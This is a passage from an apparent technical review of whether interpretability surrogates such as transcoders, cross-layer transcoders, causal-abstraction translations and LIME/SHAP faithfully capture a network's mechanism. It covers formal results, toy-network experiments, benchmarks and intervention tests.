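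The rule for matching states is straightforward at the output of an MLP, because the transcoder's vector and the MLP's vector belong to the same space and researchers can subtract one from the other. But an argument graph or a short algorithm has different kinds of states from a network, so researchers have to specify how to translate between them. The most damaging formal results concern that translation.

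### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out a general theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful account of a network. They treat both as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one. A translation converts the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening and translating give the same result in either order:

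translate(network after an intervention) = algorithm after the translated intervention

A common test is the interchange intervention, which gives part of a network the value it would have had on a different input:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the part of its state that should hold some variable of the algorithm.
2. Run the network on another input, the base, and overwrite that part with the recorded value.
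3. Make the corresponding swap in the algorithm.
4. Check whether the two outputs match.

The share of swaps with matching outputs is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Suppose the task is to read four letters and output 1 if the first pair and the second pair are alike in one respect: either both contain a repeated letter or neither does. The algorithm computes a = 1 if the first two letters match, b = 1 if the last two match, and y = 1 if a = b. Two networks solve the task perfectly:

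- Network P has h1 = a and h2 = b, and outputs 1 if h1 = h2.
- Network Q has h1 = a and h2 = 1 if a = b, and outputs h2.

Take KKMN as the base, where a = 1 and b = 0, and KLMM as the source, where a = 0 and b = 1. The correct output is 0 for both. Now swap in the source's value of a:

| Model | Hidden values on the base | After the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 0 | 1 |
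| Network P | h1 = 1, h2 = 0 | h1 = 0, h2 = 0 | 1 |
| Network Q | h1 = 1, h2 = 0 | h1 = 0, h2 = 0 | 0 |

After this swap, P behaves like the algorithm and Q does not, although the two networks have the same hidden values before and after it. A probe could read a from h1 perfectly in both networks, but Q never uses h1. Q gives the wrong output whenever the source and the base differ in a, so if both values of a are equally common, its interchange intervention accuracy is 50%.

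Geiger and colleagues also include black-box surrogates in this theory. They treat LIME as a chain of two variables, an input and an output, with no intermediate variable whose value could be swapped.

An algorithm can pass every swap and still be wrong about which input determines the target's output. The LessWrong post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a target with two inputs that are always equal and an output that depends only on the first. A simpler causal model that uses only the second input still counts as a valid abstraction, because interventions on its intermediate variable have the right effects. If the inputs became 1 and 0, the target would output 1, but the simpler model would predict 0.

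A commenter suggested adding the condition "the inputs are equal" to the explanation. The post's author replied that this would make the explanation's predictions correct but would not make it a good account of the mechanism. That seems right, but the condition would still be useful to anyone using a surrogate, because features of ordinary text often occur together and a surrogate may rely on the wrong one.

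### When the translation does the work

Network Q failed because h2 holds the answer instead of b. But a and the answer together determine b, so a cleverer translation can recover it:

a = h1, and b = 1 if h1 = h2

Swapping a means translating Q's hidden values into a and b, replacing a, and translating back. On the base input, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 become a = 1 and b = 0. Replacing a gives a = 0 and b = 0, which translates back to h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, so Q outputs 1 as the algorithm requires. This works for every pair of inputs, and the score rises from 50% to 100%. Q still ignores h1, but the translation itself now compares a with b and writes the answer into h2.

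Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is possible very generally. If researchers may use any reversible translation of each layer, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under these assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
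- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result covers swaps whose values come from real inputs or from earlier swaps. Roughly, each state identifies its input, so a translation can map the state to the correct values of the algorithm's variables. After a swap, the translation can give a state that leads to the same output as the algorithm's.

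These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that untrained transformers almost surely give different inputs different states, if one ignores rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail, because some language models cannot make every token the most likely one, but this seems rare in practice.

The theorem proves only that a suitable translation exists, and finding it might require impossible amounts of data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained translations, using reversible neural networks for the nonlinear ones. On a version of the four-letter task with vectors in place of letters, linear translations did much worse in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers. Nonlinear translations scored nearly perfectly in every layer, so the poor linear result is not evidence that the network had already combined the two comparisons by the third layer, as Q does.

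They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to", where the right continuation is "Anna". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names repeat. A nonlinear translation reached 100% agreement even on untrained models. Those models cannot do the task, so the translation must have supplied the ability to pick the right name. It also worked on new sentences, so testing on held-out data did not reveal the problem.

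The usual reply is to restrict translations to linear ones, which does exclude the trick that rescued Q. Consider two swaps that both change a from 0 to 1. In each swap, the source and base have the same h2, which is 0 in the first swap and 1 in the second. A linear translation moves h2 by the same amount in both, but the algorithm requires h2 to rise in the first and fall in the second.

Restricting translations to linear ones also helps in practice. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, the scores of linear translations roughly followed the model's accuracy, while the most complex translation scored nearly 100% throughout. But linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

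Restricting translations to linear ones can miss a real mechanism if a network stores a variable nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a causal variable represented nonlinearly in a pretrained language model, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations. This is only moderately reassuring because researchers search mostly with linear methods, which would tend to miss exceptions. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear translations where there is reason to expect linear representations. In other cases, they see no principled way to balance a translation's complexity against its score.

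In their experiments, the nonlinear translation scored poorly when the training and test sentences contained different names. A translation that captured how the model represents the order of names should also work for names it has not seen. Researchers could use the same check on any surrogate with a trained translation by holding out whole categories of words instead of random sentences.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) distinguishes exact agreement under interventions from constructive abstraction, which also requires each variable to have its own group of neurons, with no overlap. Exact agreement alone does not determine where the network represents each variable. P meets the stricter requirement, but Q does not, because neither of its hidden values determines b.

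These results are a bigger problem for some surrogates than for others. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output directly, so it needs no translation at that point. Latent Debate's logit lens is a translation, but the target's own output weights fix it in advance. The tuned lens is at more risk because it learns from the target's answers, although it is only a linear map plus a constant. The greatest risk comes from putting a large trained network between the target's states and the explanation, since that network may be able to do the task itself.

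### Many explanations of one small network

Even without a flexible translation, one network can have a great many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched networks small enough to list the possible explanations. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, like the small network in the SpArX paper.

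They first deleted neurons and connections from the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. Labelling the neurons in each circuit with logic gates that fitted the activations gave an average of 536 interpretations per circuit. They then started from two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with at least one for each algorithm.

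One neuron can fit several gates. Suppose its activation is x1 + x2, where both inputs are binary, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if every value above 0 counts as "true", and AND if only 2 does. Later neurons rule out some labels, because the labels have to be consistent across the whole circuit, but evidently not enough to leave a single interpretation.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

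The raw counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single unimportant connection count separately, as do two placements of the same algorithm. The networks are also tiny and perform Boolean tasks, and a language model trained on many tasks may allow fewer alternatives. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that someone would have to demonstrate it. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

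Every explanation they counted has parts assigned to particular neurons of the same network. All of them mirror the target in that sense, yet many describe different algorithms, so building a surrogate with the target's layout is not enough by itself to single out one of them.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. If several explanations predict what a model will do and help people control it, one might accept them all. This is reasonable for many practical purposes, but anyone who does so gives up the claim that a particular surrogate shows how the target works. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation was not enough to single one out.

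A better response is to look for an intervention on which the explanations disagree. Two algorithms may pass the same swaps but predict different results when two neurons are changed together. Making that change in the network shows which prediction, if either, is right. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three partial safeguards against contrived translations: using such joint interventions, giving each variable a separate group of neurons, and penalising translations that ignore real causal influences. If no possible intervention separates two explanations, they may differ only in description.

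### When two interpretations count as the same

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask the possibly easier question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever that algorithm is. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva approximate them. They start with a model and alter components that do not contribute to the task, producing variants that should have the same interpretation. To compare two models, they check whether one model's hidden states are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, where "closer" means easier to convert by a linear map. The resulting score, called congruity, is 0 if the model's own variant is always closer and 1 if each is closer half the time.

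They tested this on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs could hardly distinguish them. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, congruity was also much higher within the GPT-2 and Pythia families than between them, which fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

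This is good evidence that hidden states contain information about the algorithm that outputs do not contain. But to judge surrogates with this method, researchers must know beforehand which components matter for the task, and the method relies on the same assumption of linearity as the restricted translations. Researchers also train many architecture-mirroring surrogates to reproduce the target's internal vectors, so such a surrogate could score well even if it computes those vectors differently.

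### How errors compound across blocks

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) bounds how far errors can compound when a surrogate replaces each block of a transformer (one layer, with its attention and MLP). The bound uses each block's Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how much the block can stretch the distance between two inputs. If L = 2, inputs 0.1 apart produce outputs at most 0.2 apart.

Suppose the surrogate's state already differs from the target's by e. The next surrogate block can turn this into a difference of at most L·e, and its own inaccuracy adds at most ε. So

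error after a block ≤ L × (error before it) + ε

With three blocks, ε = 0.1 and L = 2, the bound is 0.1 after the first block, 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 after the second, and 2 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7 after the third. In general, each block's error gets multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all later blocks:

total error ≤ ε₁·L₂·L₃ + ε₂·L₃ + ε₃

Andric checked the general theorem with the proof assistant Lean. The theorem assumes that ε limits the error for every possible input, which nobody can measure, but the proof uses each block's error only at states the target itself reaches. So for prompts where someone has measured these errors, the remaining difficulty is the Lipschitz constants.

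Andric calculated upper limits on L for five of TinyLlama's 22 blocks, and they ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000. If L were 100,000 for each of the 21 later blocks, an error of 0.002 in the first block alone would add 2 × 10¹⁰² to the bound, whereas the largest difference he observed was about 2.

Real errors seem to grow far more slowly. In one experiment, Andric reduced the output of an MLP in block 15 to a third of its normal size. This changed the state there by up to 4.26 and the final state by up to 42.23, about ten times as much. That is an average growth factor of roughly 1.5 for each of the six later blocks. The experiment tested only one kind of change on a small set of prompts, so it cannot replace a guaranteed limit.

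BlockCert also issues a certificate for each block, recording the measured errors so that anyone can recheck them. A TinyLlama model built entirely from surrogate blocks had almost exactly the same perplexity as the original. This was expected because the surrogate blocks were copies with the original weights, and the errors came only from numerical differences. The experiment tests the certification procedure but does not show how well a simplified, readable surrogate would perform.

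Even a certificate with zero error would not show which mechanism a block uses. In the earlier three-input example, the target and Surrogate B could replace each other as blocks with ε = 0, even though their mechanisms differ. The bound shows that small errors at each block limit the final error. It doesn't support the reverse inference that a surrogate with accurate outputs computes them the way the target does.

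### What a behavioural test can support

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a behavioural criterion supports conclusions only about differences that show up in behaviour, a point they take from an earlier paper by Šekrst. Two mechanisms that give the same outputs in every test must count as equally faithful by that criterion, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the target.

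The main example is the natural language autoencoder, which uses one language model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description scores well if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Suppose a description reads "active on words like 'sorry', because the model is about to soften bad news". If the part about "sorry" is enough to identify the activation, the part about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score.

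Šekrst and Geld describe output agreement as the criterion for a CLT's faithfulness. This is a little unfair, because Ameisen and colleagues also fit their CLTs to the output of every MLP. But the argument still applies to the behaviour of each MLP.

Interventions on the original model are a partial exception. In a case Šekrst and Geld discuss, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to find features for Texas and replaced them inside Claude with features for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento". A surrogate that misrepresented Claude would tend to predict effects that Claude did not show. Šekrst and Geld think this reduces the problem without removing it, because the features still belong to the transcoder. The test is still much harder to pass by accident than a swap through a flexible translation,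 because training fixed the CLT's features before anyone chose the intervention.

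## Experiments on small networks whose mechanism is known

The formal results show that a surrogate can match its target while using a different mechanism, but not whether ordinary training produces such surrogates. This is hard to test on a language model because nobody has an independent account of its mechanism to compare with the surrogate's. Some researchers therefore build surrogates of networks that they wrote by hand or trained under tight constraints, and check whether the surrogates recover the known mechanism.

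### A transcoder that memorises a data point

The target in Olah's toy model is a single layer that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs. It needs only two ReLU neurons per input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

One neuron handles positive values and the other handles negative values, and each neuron receives at most one input. In the training data, each input is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data learns neurons almost identical to the target's.

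Olah then changed the data but not the target. In 5% of the training examples, the input was now the same point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

p · ReLU(λ(p·x) − b)

Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. On the input p, the dot product p·x is 3, so the feature has an activation of 1 and writes the correct answer by itself. The target has no such unit and handles p like any other input, so anyone who read the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the target had memorised p. Real models very likely do memorise some of their training data, and in those cases a feature like this would be correct. Its presence alone therefore can't show whether a model has memorised an input.

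A transcoder learns such a feature only if the data repeat a point and training penalises active features. The transcoder would otherwise need three active features to handle p, one for each nonzero input, but with the extra feature it needs only one. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product controlled how much the transcoder memorised. Both conditions are common in practice, since web text contains many passages that recur word for word, and transcoders need sparsity to be readable.

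### Matching the Jacobian

The false feature's output differs from the target's when the input moves slightly away from p. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, the target outputs (0.9, 1, 1) in the first three positions, but the feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of each output's sensitivity to each input. For the first three inputs and outputs at p, the target's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the feature's has ones everywhere.

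Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices to the training loss:

‖J(target) − J(transcoder)‖²

In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing whole Jacobians would be far too expensive for a language model, so Olah draws a random vector v and uses

K · ‖J(target)·v − J(transcoder)·v‖²

which has the same average value if the constant K is right. This only requires knowing how the two outputs respond to a small step in the direction v. In the toy model it removed the false feature, although the features for the three inputs involved in p remained slightly distorted.

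A transcoder can partly get around this penalty. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, but its output changes steeply, so it can correct the Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. Olah found that a tanh penalty, like the one in CLT training, helps significantly.

A perfect match may not be desirable. Language models seem to spread many features over shared neurons, which is called superposition. If one active feature uses ten neurons, all ten become sensitive to small changes, including changes that matter only to other features they help represent. Olah regards this extra sensitivity as an artefact that a transcoder should not copy.

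Lindsey, Chen and colleagues point out in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that a transcoder cannot fully match how a layer responds to small changes in its input. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond to such changes in at most 50 independent directions. When they compared Jacobians, which describe these responses, in an 18-layer language model, the match seemed to get worse as the transcoders got larger. They instead use linear maps in place of features, with only a few active at once. Each map can cover many directions, and the match was substantially better with the same number of active units.

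*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a result for a real model, Gemma 3 4B. The cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely copy a single MLP neuron. This seems to count against the remaining features, but because of superposition, nobody knows how high the similarity should be for a faithful transcoder.

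### Two steps that become a lookup table

Olah's target has only one layer, so the transcoder could not skip any steps. Georg Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is +1 (true) or −1 (false). The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

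The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

When a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, the first layer computes e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and h = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, while f and g are 0. The second layer then computes i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, so the output is true. If c and d were equal, only e would be 1, so i would be 0. The inputs, the four intermediate values and the output each have their own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

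Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure it used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each detect one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and write the intermediate values and the final answer directly. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding values.

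The CLT's account of how the network reaches the answer is a lookup table. Its four main entries amount to rules such as "output true if a and d are true and b and c are false", which a black-box rule learner could have found from the inputs and outputs alone. Although the CLT had access to the target's intermediate values and reproduced every one, its account contains no more information about how the network works than such rules do.

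The per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, but they kept the second step. Their second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, and become active only when the expression is true. The original inputs a, b, c and d are still in the residual stream at that point, but recognising the true cases from them takes four features, rather than the one needed with the intermediate values.

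A simplified lookup table shows what the difference means for someone who uses the surrogate to make predictions. Let it compute i as the sum of four features, one for each choice of signs in

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

This gives the right answer on all 16 inputs. The table below compares it with the target.

| a, b, c, d | Change | Target's e, f, g, h | Target's i | Lookup table's i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
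| 1, −1, −1, 1 | none | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | e set to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | none | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, −1, 1, 1 | none | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

Setting e to 0 changes the target's answer but not the lookup table's, because the lookup table's i does not depend on e. The same is true of the trained CLT, since none of its second-layer features are active.

Whether Jacobian matching would have caught this problem depends on which Jacobians one compares. Near the input in the first row, the target and the simplified lookup table both compute i = a − b − c + d − 3, so their sensitivities to the original inputs are identical. Comparing the second layers separately does reveal the problem, because only the target's i changes with e.

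### Why the training loss favours the shortcut

Lange and colleagues argue that the shortcut follows from the CLT's sparsity penalty, which uses the joint length of a feature's decoder vectors. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The joint length is

√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2

whereas the four separate lengths add up to 4. Writing to three extra layers therefore only doubles the joint length.

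The tanh in the usual CLT penalty further reduces the relative penalty on a feature that writes to several layers. If the activation and the constant inside the tanh multiply to 1, four features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 4 × tanh(1) ≈ 3.05, while a single feature that writes to all four has a penalty of tanh(2) ≈ 0.96. In the Boolean network, a faithful surrogate needs three active features on the input traced above, for e, h and i, while the lookup table needs one. The loss doesn't reward keeping the intermediate step, so if both versions reconstruct the outputs equally well, training favors the lookup table.

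Lange and colleagues think the most promising fix to try soon is to add up the separate lengths instead of using the joint length. A commenter on their work tried this while training CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers. This may be because, if the sum goes inside the tanh, the penalty for the feature that writes to four layers rises only from tanh(2) ≈ 0.96 to tanh(4) ≈ 1.00. Applying a tanh to each layer's decoder separately would raise the penalty to 3.05, which removes the advantage of using one feature to write to several layers.

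Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. CLTs would also take much less compute to train. But this would not help with the Boolean network, where the shortcut reaches only one layer ahead.

The shortcut is unusually easy in the toy model because there are only 16 inputs. With ten XOR pairs instead of two, the target's method would need 21 neurons, but a lookup table would need an entry for each of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 true cases. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be infeasible for larger problems, which would force a CLT to keep more of the intermediate steps. The experiment shows that the loss can reward the wrong mechanism, but they offer only preliminary evidence on how often this happens in a language model.

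### Whether the mechanism matters if the predictions are right

One commenter thought an unfaithful surrogate is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The commenter asked Lange and colleagues to show inputs on which the CLT's outputs differ from the target's, and suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1. The last row of the table above shows such an input for the simplified lookup table. With a = 2, the target outputs 1 even though c XOR d is false, and the lookup table fails to predict this mistake.

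Lange and colleagues agreed that the test would be useful but said that faithfulness is a stronger requirement. Two models might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. They would give the same output for every input, but an accurate account of one would still be false of the other. This did not persuade the commenter. Another commenter asked whether the observed circuit matters, given that a single layer can compute the whole function. Lange and colleagues answered that a CLT is meant to teach people how the original model solved the task, which perfect reconstruction does not guarantee.

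The first commenter seems to be right if a user only runs the target as it is, because a difference that no input reveals can't cause a wrong prediction. But people also want to edit models, for example to delete a dangerous capability without damaging the others. Removing the step that adds a number to a running total would ruin the two multipliers in different ways. The row with e set to 0 shows that predictions about edits depend on the mechanism even when predictions about inputs do not.

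### Language models with known neurons

Experiments on hand-built networks don't show whether surrogates do better on a network that learned from real text. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to the output for any token. The output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, which is the kind of structure that transcoders and sparse autoencoders are designed to find.

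They trained one surrogate of each type on the middle layer, and gave both the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. For every real neuron, they then found the learned vector closest in direction to the one that the neuron writes:

| Surrogate | Reconstruction error | Average similarity to the real vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.038 | 0.465 |

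A similarity of 1 is a perfect match. Random vectors would score roughly 0.24, because the measure takes the best of 8,192 candidates in a space of only 256 dimensions.

The transcoder clearly outperforms the autoencoder, even though its task is harder because it must predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, while the autoencoder receives the output itself. Korznikov and colleagues think that having to reproduce the whole mapping from input to output rules out convenient but false features. This is a reason to model what a component does instead of only what its output contains.

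Still, 0.709 is low for a surrogate that could have copied the MLP exactly. Its error is only 1%, so a small error evidently does not mean that a transcoder has found the real units. The average may somewhat understate the match, because it gives rarely active neurons as much weight as constantly active ones, while the reconstruction error depends mostly on those that are often active. Copying the precise form of the MLP made little difference, since a transcoder with a different rule for choosing active features scored 0.701.

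Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a similar test on an MLP from Gemma 3 4B. They trained new MLPs with the same architecture to reproduce its outputs, then counted how many of the original's 10,240 neurons had a close match in the copy, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the input and the output weights. These are the results at full and reduced width:

| Neurons in the copy | Original neurons with a match |
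|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% |

The full-width copy left only 2.3% of the output variance unexplained, but it had no match for more than a quarter of the neurons. With a stricter threshold of 0.9, it matched only 52.2%. The neurons it missed tended to have weaker activations.

The smallest copy still accounted for about 85% of the variance, with almost none of the original neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced how one student network made up for lacking the original's neuron that responds to an opening bracket in an aside. The student's neuron for em-dashes pushed the output in a suitable direction at roughly the right moments, with help from neurons for other punctuation and for digits. An explanation that listed the student's neurons would therefore describe a different division of labour from the original's.

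These experiments test whether a surrogate recovers the target's units, but not whether it recovers an algorithm, because nobody wrote one into these models. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* comes closer to testing that, because it uses a task that researchers had already partly reverse-engineered in GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found that certain MLP neurons promote years later than the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones.

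Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 Small and examined the features that most influenced the answer to this prompt. The features were clearly relevant, since several became active before the larger numbers in a sequence, but they did not compare years as the known neurons do. One strongly promoted years above 60 whatever the year in the prompt, so it would favour 62 even after 90. Another had an effect only for starting years between 6 and 14, where it promoted answers from about 10 to 30.

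Many features with narrow ranges could add up to a general comparison, just as lookup entries added up to the Boolean function. Lindsey and colleagues describe something similar for addition, where transcoders learn separate features for individual sums such as 6 + 9, although other research suggests that models represent numbers geometrically. They call the lookup description accurate in some sense, but say that it misses key structure. The evidence from Goodfire is weaker than that from the Boolean network. The features came from a single prompt, and the analysis measured only each feature's direct effect on the answer, so it left out effects through later features. Hanna, Liu and Variengien also described only part of the mechanism.

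### Benchmarks with planted circuits

*Tracr* (2023) compiles human-readable programs, such as one that sorts a list, into transformer weights, so the resulting model's whole algorithm is known. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used four of these compiled models to test whether a method based on sparse autoencoders could pick out the attention components that each program uses. The method scored a perfect 1.0 on all four.

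This was an easy test, because a component counted as part of the program if it wrote anything substantial to the residual stream. The method only had to separate components that do something from those that do almost nothing. It did not have to work out what the program was, which a surrogate explanation is meant to do.

Compiled models also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. To get more realistic models, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 transformers to implement known circuits. They trained each one to respond to interchange interventions as the planted algorithm does. That alone would let the transformer do some of the computation outside the circuit, so they also swapped values there and penalised any change in the output. They trained the 16 main models until they scored 100%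 on held-out data for both kinds of intervention.

The planted circuit is much better established than a circuit found after training, because researchers fixed which component holds which variable before training began. But it is guaranteed only for the kind of input the model was trained on. Gupta and colleagues note that components outside the circuit may behave differently on other inputs.

Gupta and colleagues used the benchmark to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which deletes connections and checks the effect, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. These methods select parts of the target instead of building a surrogate for it. The researchers say the benchmark would also suit sparse autoencoders, which ought to recover the values in the planted circuit. They left that comparison out because each model performs a single task and has too few features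 to show superposition. Transcoders face the same difficulty, since a network simple enough for us to know its algorithm may lack the superposition they are designed to handle.

Tests of black-box surrogates have been simpler, checking only whether the surrogates find the right inputs. In a logistic regression on text, each word's true contribution is known to be its weight times its value. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021) compared the most important words in one such model with those that LIME and SHAP reported. SHAP's list differed from the true list by one word, while LIME's shared only two words with it, "intubated" and the stem "unrespons". LIME's result is surprisingly poor, given the proof that it finds the right features in a linear model. However, the proof assumes enough samples and suitable settings, which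 a default run on a long text may not provide.

*Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification* (2021) generated strings labeled by known rules, trained classifiers on them, and scored how well LIME and SHAP identified the relevant characters. SHAP did better on average, and both did worse as the rules became more complex. However, knowing the rule behind the labels doesn't establish what a classifier learned. If it learned the wrong rule, a faithful explanation of it would score badly. The scores correlated with the classifiers' accuracy (0.62 for SHAP and 0.46 for LIME), so some of the low scores may be due to the classifiers rather than to LIME and SHAP.

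## Interventions and controls in trained language models

Researchers have no known correct explanation of a trained language model to compare a surrogate with, so they test surrogates less directly. One way is to change something inside the model and check whether the surrogate predicts the consequences. Another is to apply the same surrogate-building method where it should fail, such as on a model with random weights, and check whether the results still look good.

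### Removing a feature from the model

Ameisen and colleagues tested their attribution graphs by changing features and injecting the result into the underlying model. This takes some care with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), because one feature writes to many layers. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and the real layer-3 MLP depends partly on what layer 2 wrote. If a researcher subtracts the feature at both layers while the model also recomputes layer 3, part of its effect counts twice. Their solution, constrained patching, has three steps:

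1. Choose a range of layers and record the MLP outputs there in an ordinary run.
2. Change the feature's activation and adjust each recorded output by the resulting difference in what the feature writes.
3. Hold the MLPs in the range at these adjusted outputs and let the model compute the later layers itself, with the attention patterns still frozen.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and the graph showed one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 but kept the right tens digit. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for the 9 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91. The last-digit path seems to be separate from the others, although the exact digits Claude gave may be partly luck.

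Case studies like this are a lenient test. The team usually changed several related features at once, tried different ranges of layers, and used the range with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often changed the output too little, so they had to push them to negative multiples of their original activations. They suspect that even correctly identified features capture only part of the mechanism.

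Ameisen and colleagues ran a more systematic test on 20 prompts. They removed the features in each graph one at a time and measured how much the downstream features changed. They then compared these changes with the influence between each pair of features in the graph, including indirect paths. The average rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. A feature's influence in the graph also predicted how much removing it would change the model's output, and was a better predictor than its activation or its direct edge to the output.

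The 0.72 is a less strict measure of agreement than it may sound, because it compares only how the effects rank by absolute value, not their exact sizes or signs. If the graph showed one feature exciting another when it really suppressed it, the pair could still count in the graph's favour.

### Effects that the test guarantees

Some of the agreement follows from the design of the experiment. Suppose feature A directly excites feature B in a graph. If the patched layers reach up to B, removing A must lower B's input by roughly A's direct contribution, whatever the model's MLPs do, because the residual stream is a sum and the attention patterns cannot change. Ameisen and colleagues point out that experiments are almost guaranteed to confirm direct effects of this kind.

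The effect on C is informative because the CLT computes B from the residual stream, and the model itself has no such unit. C will fall as predicted only if the model's own MLPs respond to the loss of A by writing less of what B writes. The 0.72 correlation combines direct and knock-on effects, so it could well be lower for knock-on effects alone.

A forced effect can seem to confirm the wrong mechanism. In the Boolean network from the previous section, the CLT skips the intermediate step, but patching both layers would still remove the answer, as the CLT's graph predicts. Patching only the first layer would reveal the mistake.

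### Comparing the response of the whole surrogate

Ameisen and colleagues also perturbed the local replacement model and the target in the same way and compared how their internal states changed. The perturbations were adding a random vector to the residual stream, adding a feature's encoder vector, and changing an earlier feature. They calculated each model's response by subtracting the states of an unperturbed run from those of the perturbed run.

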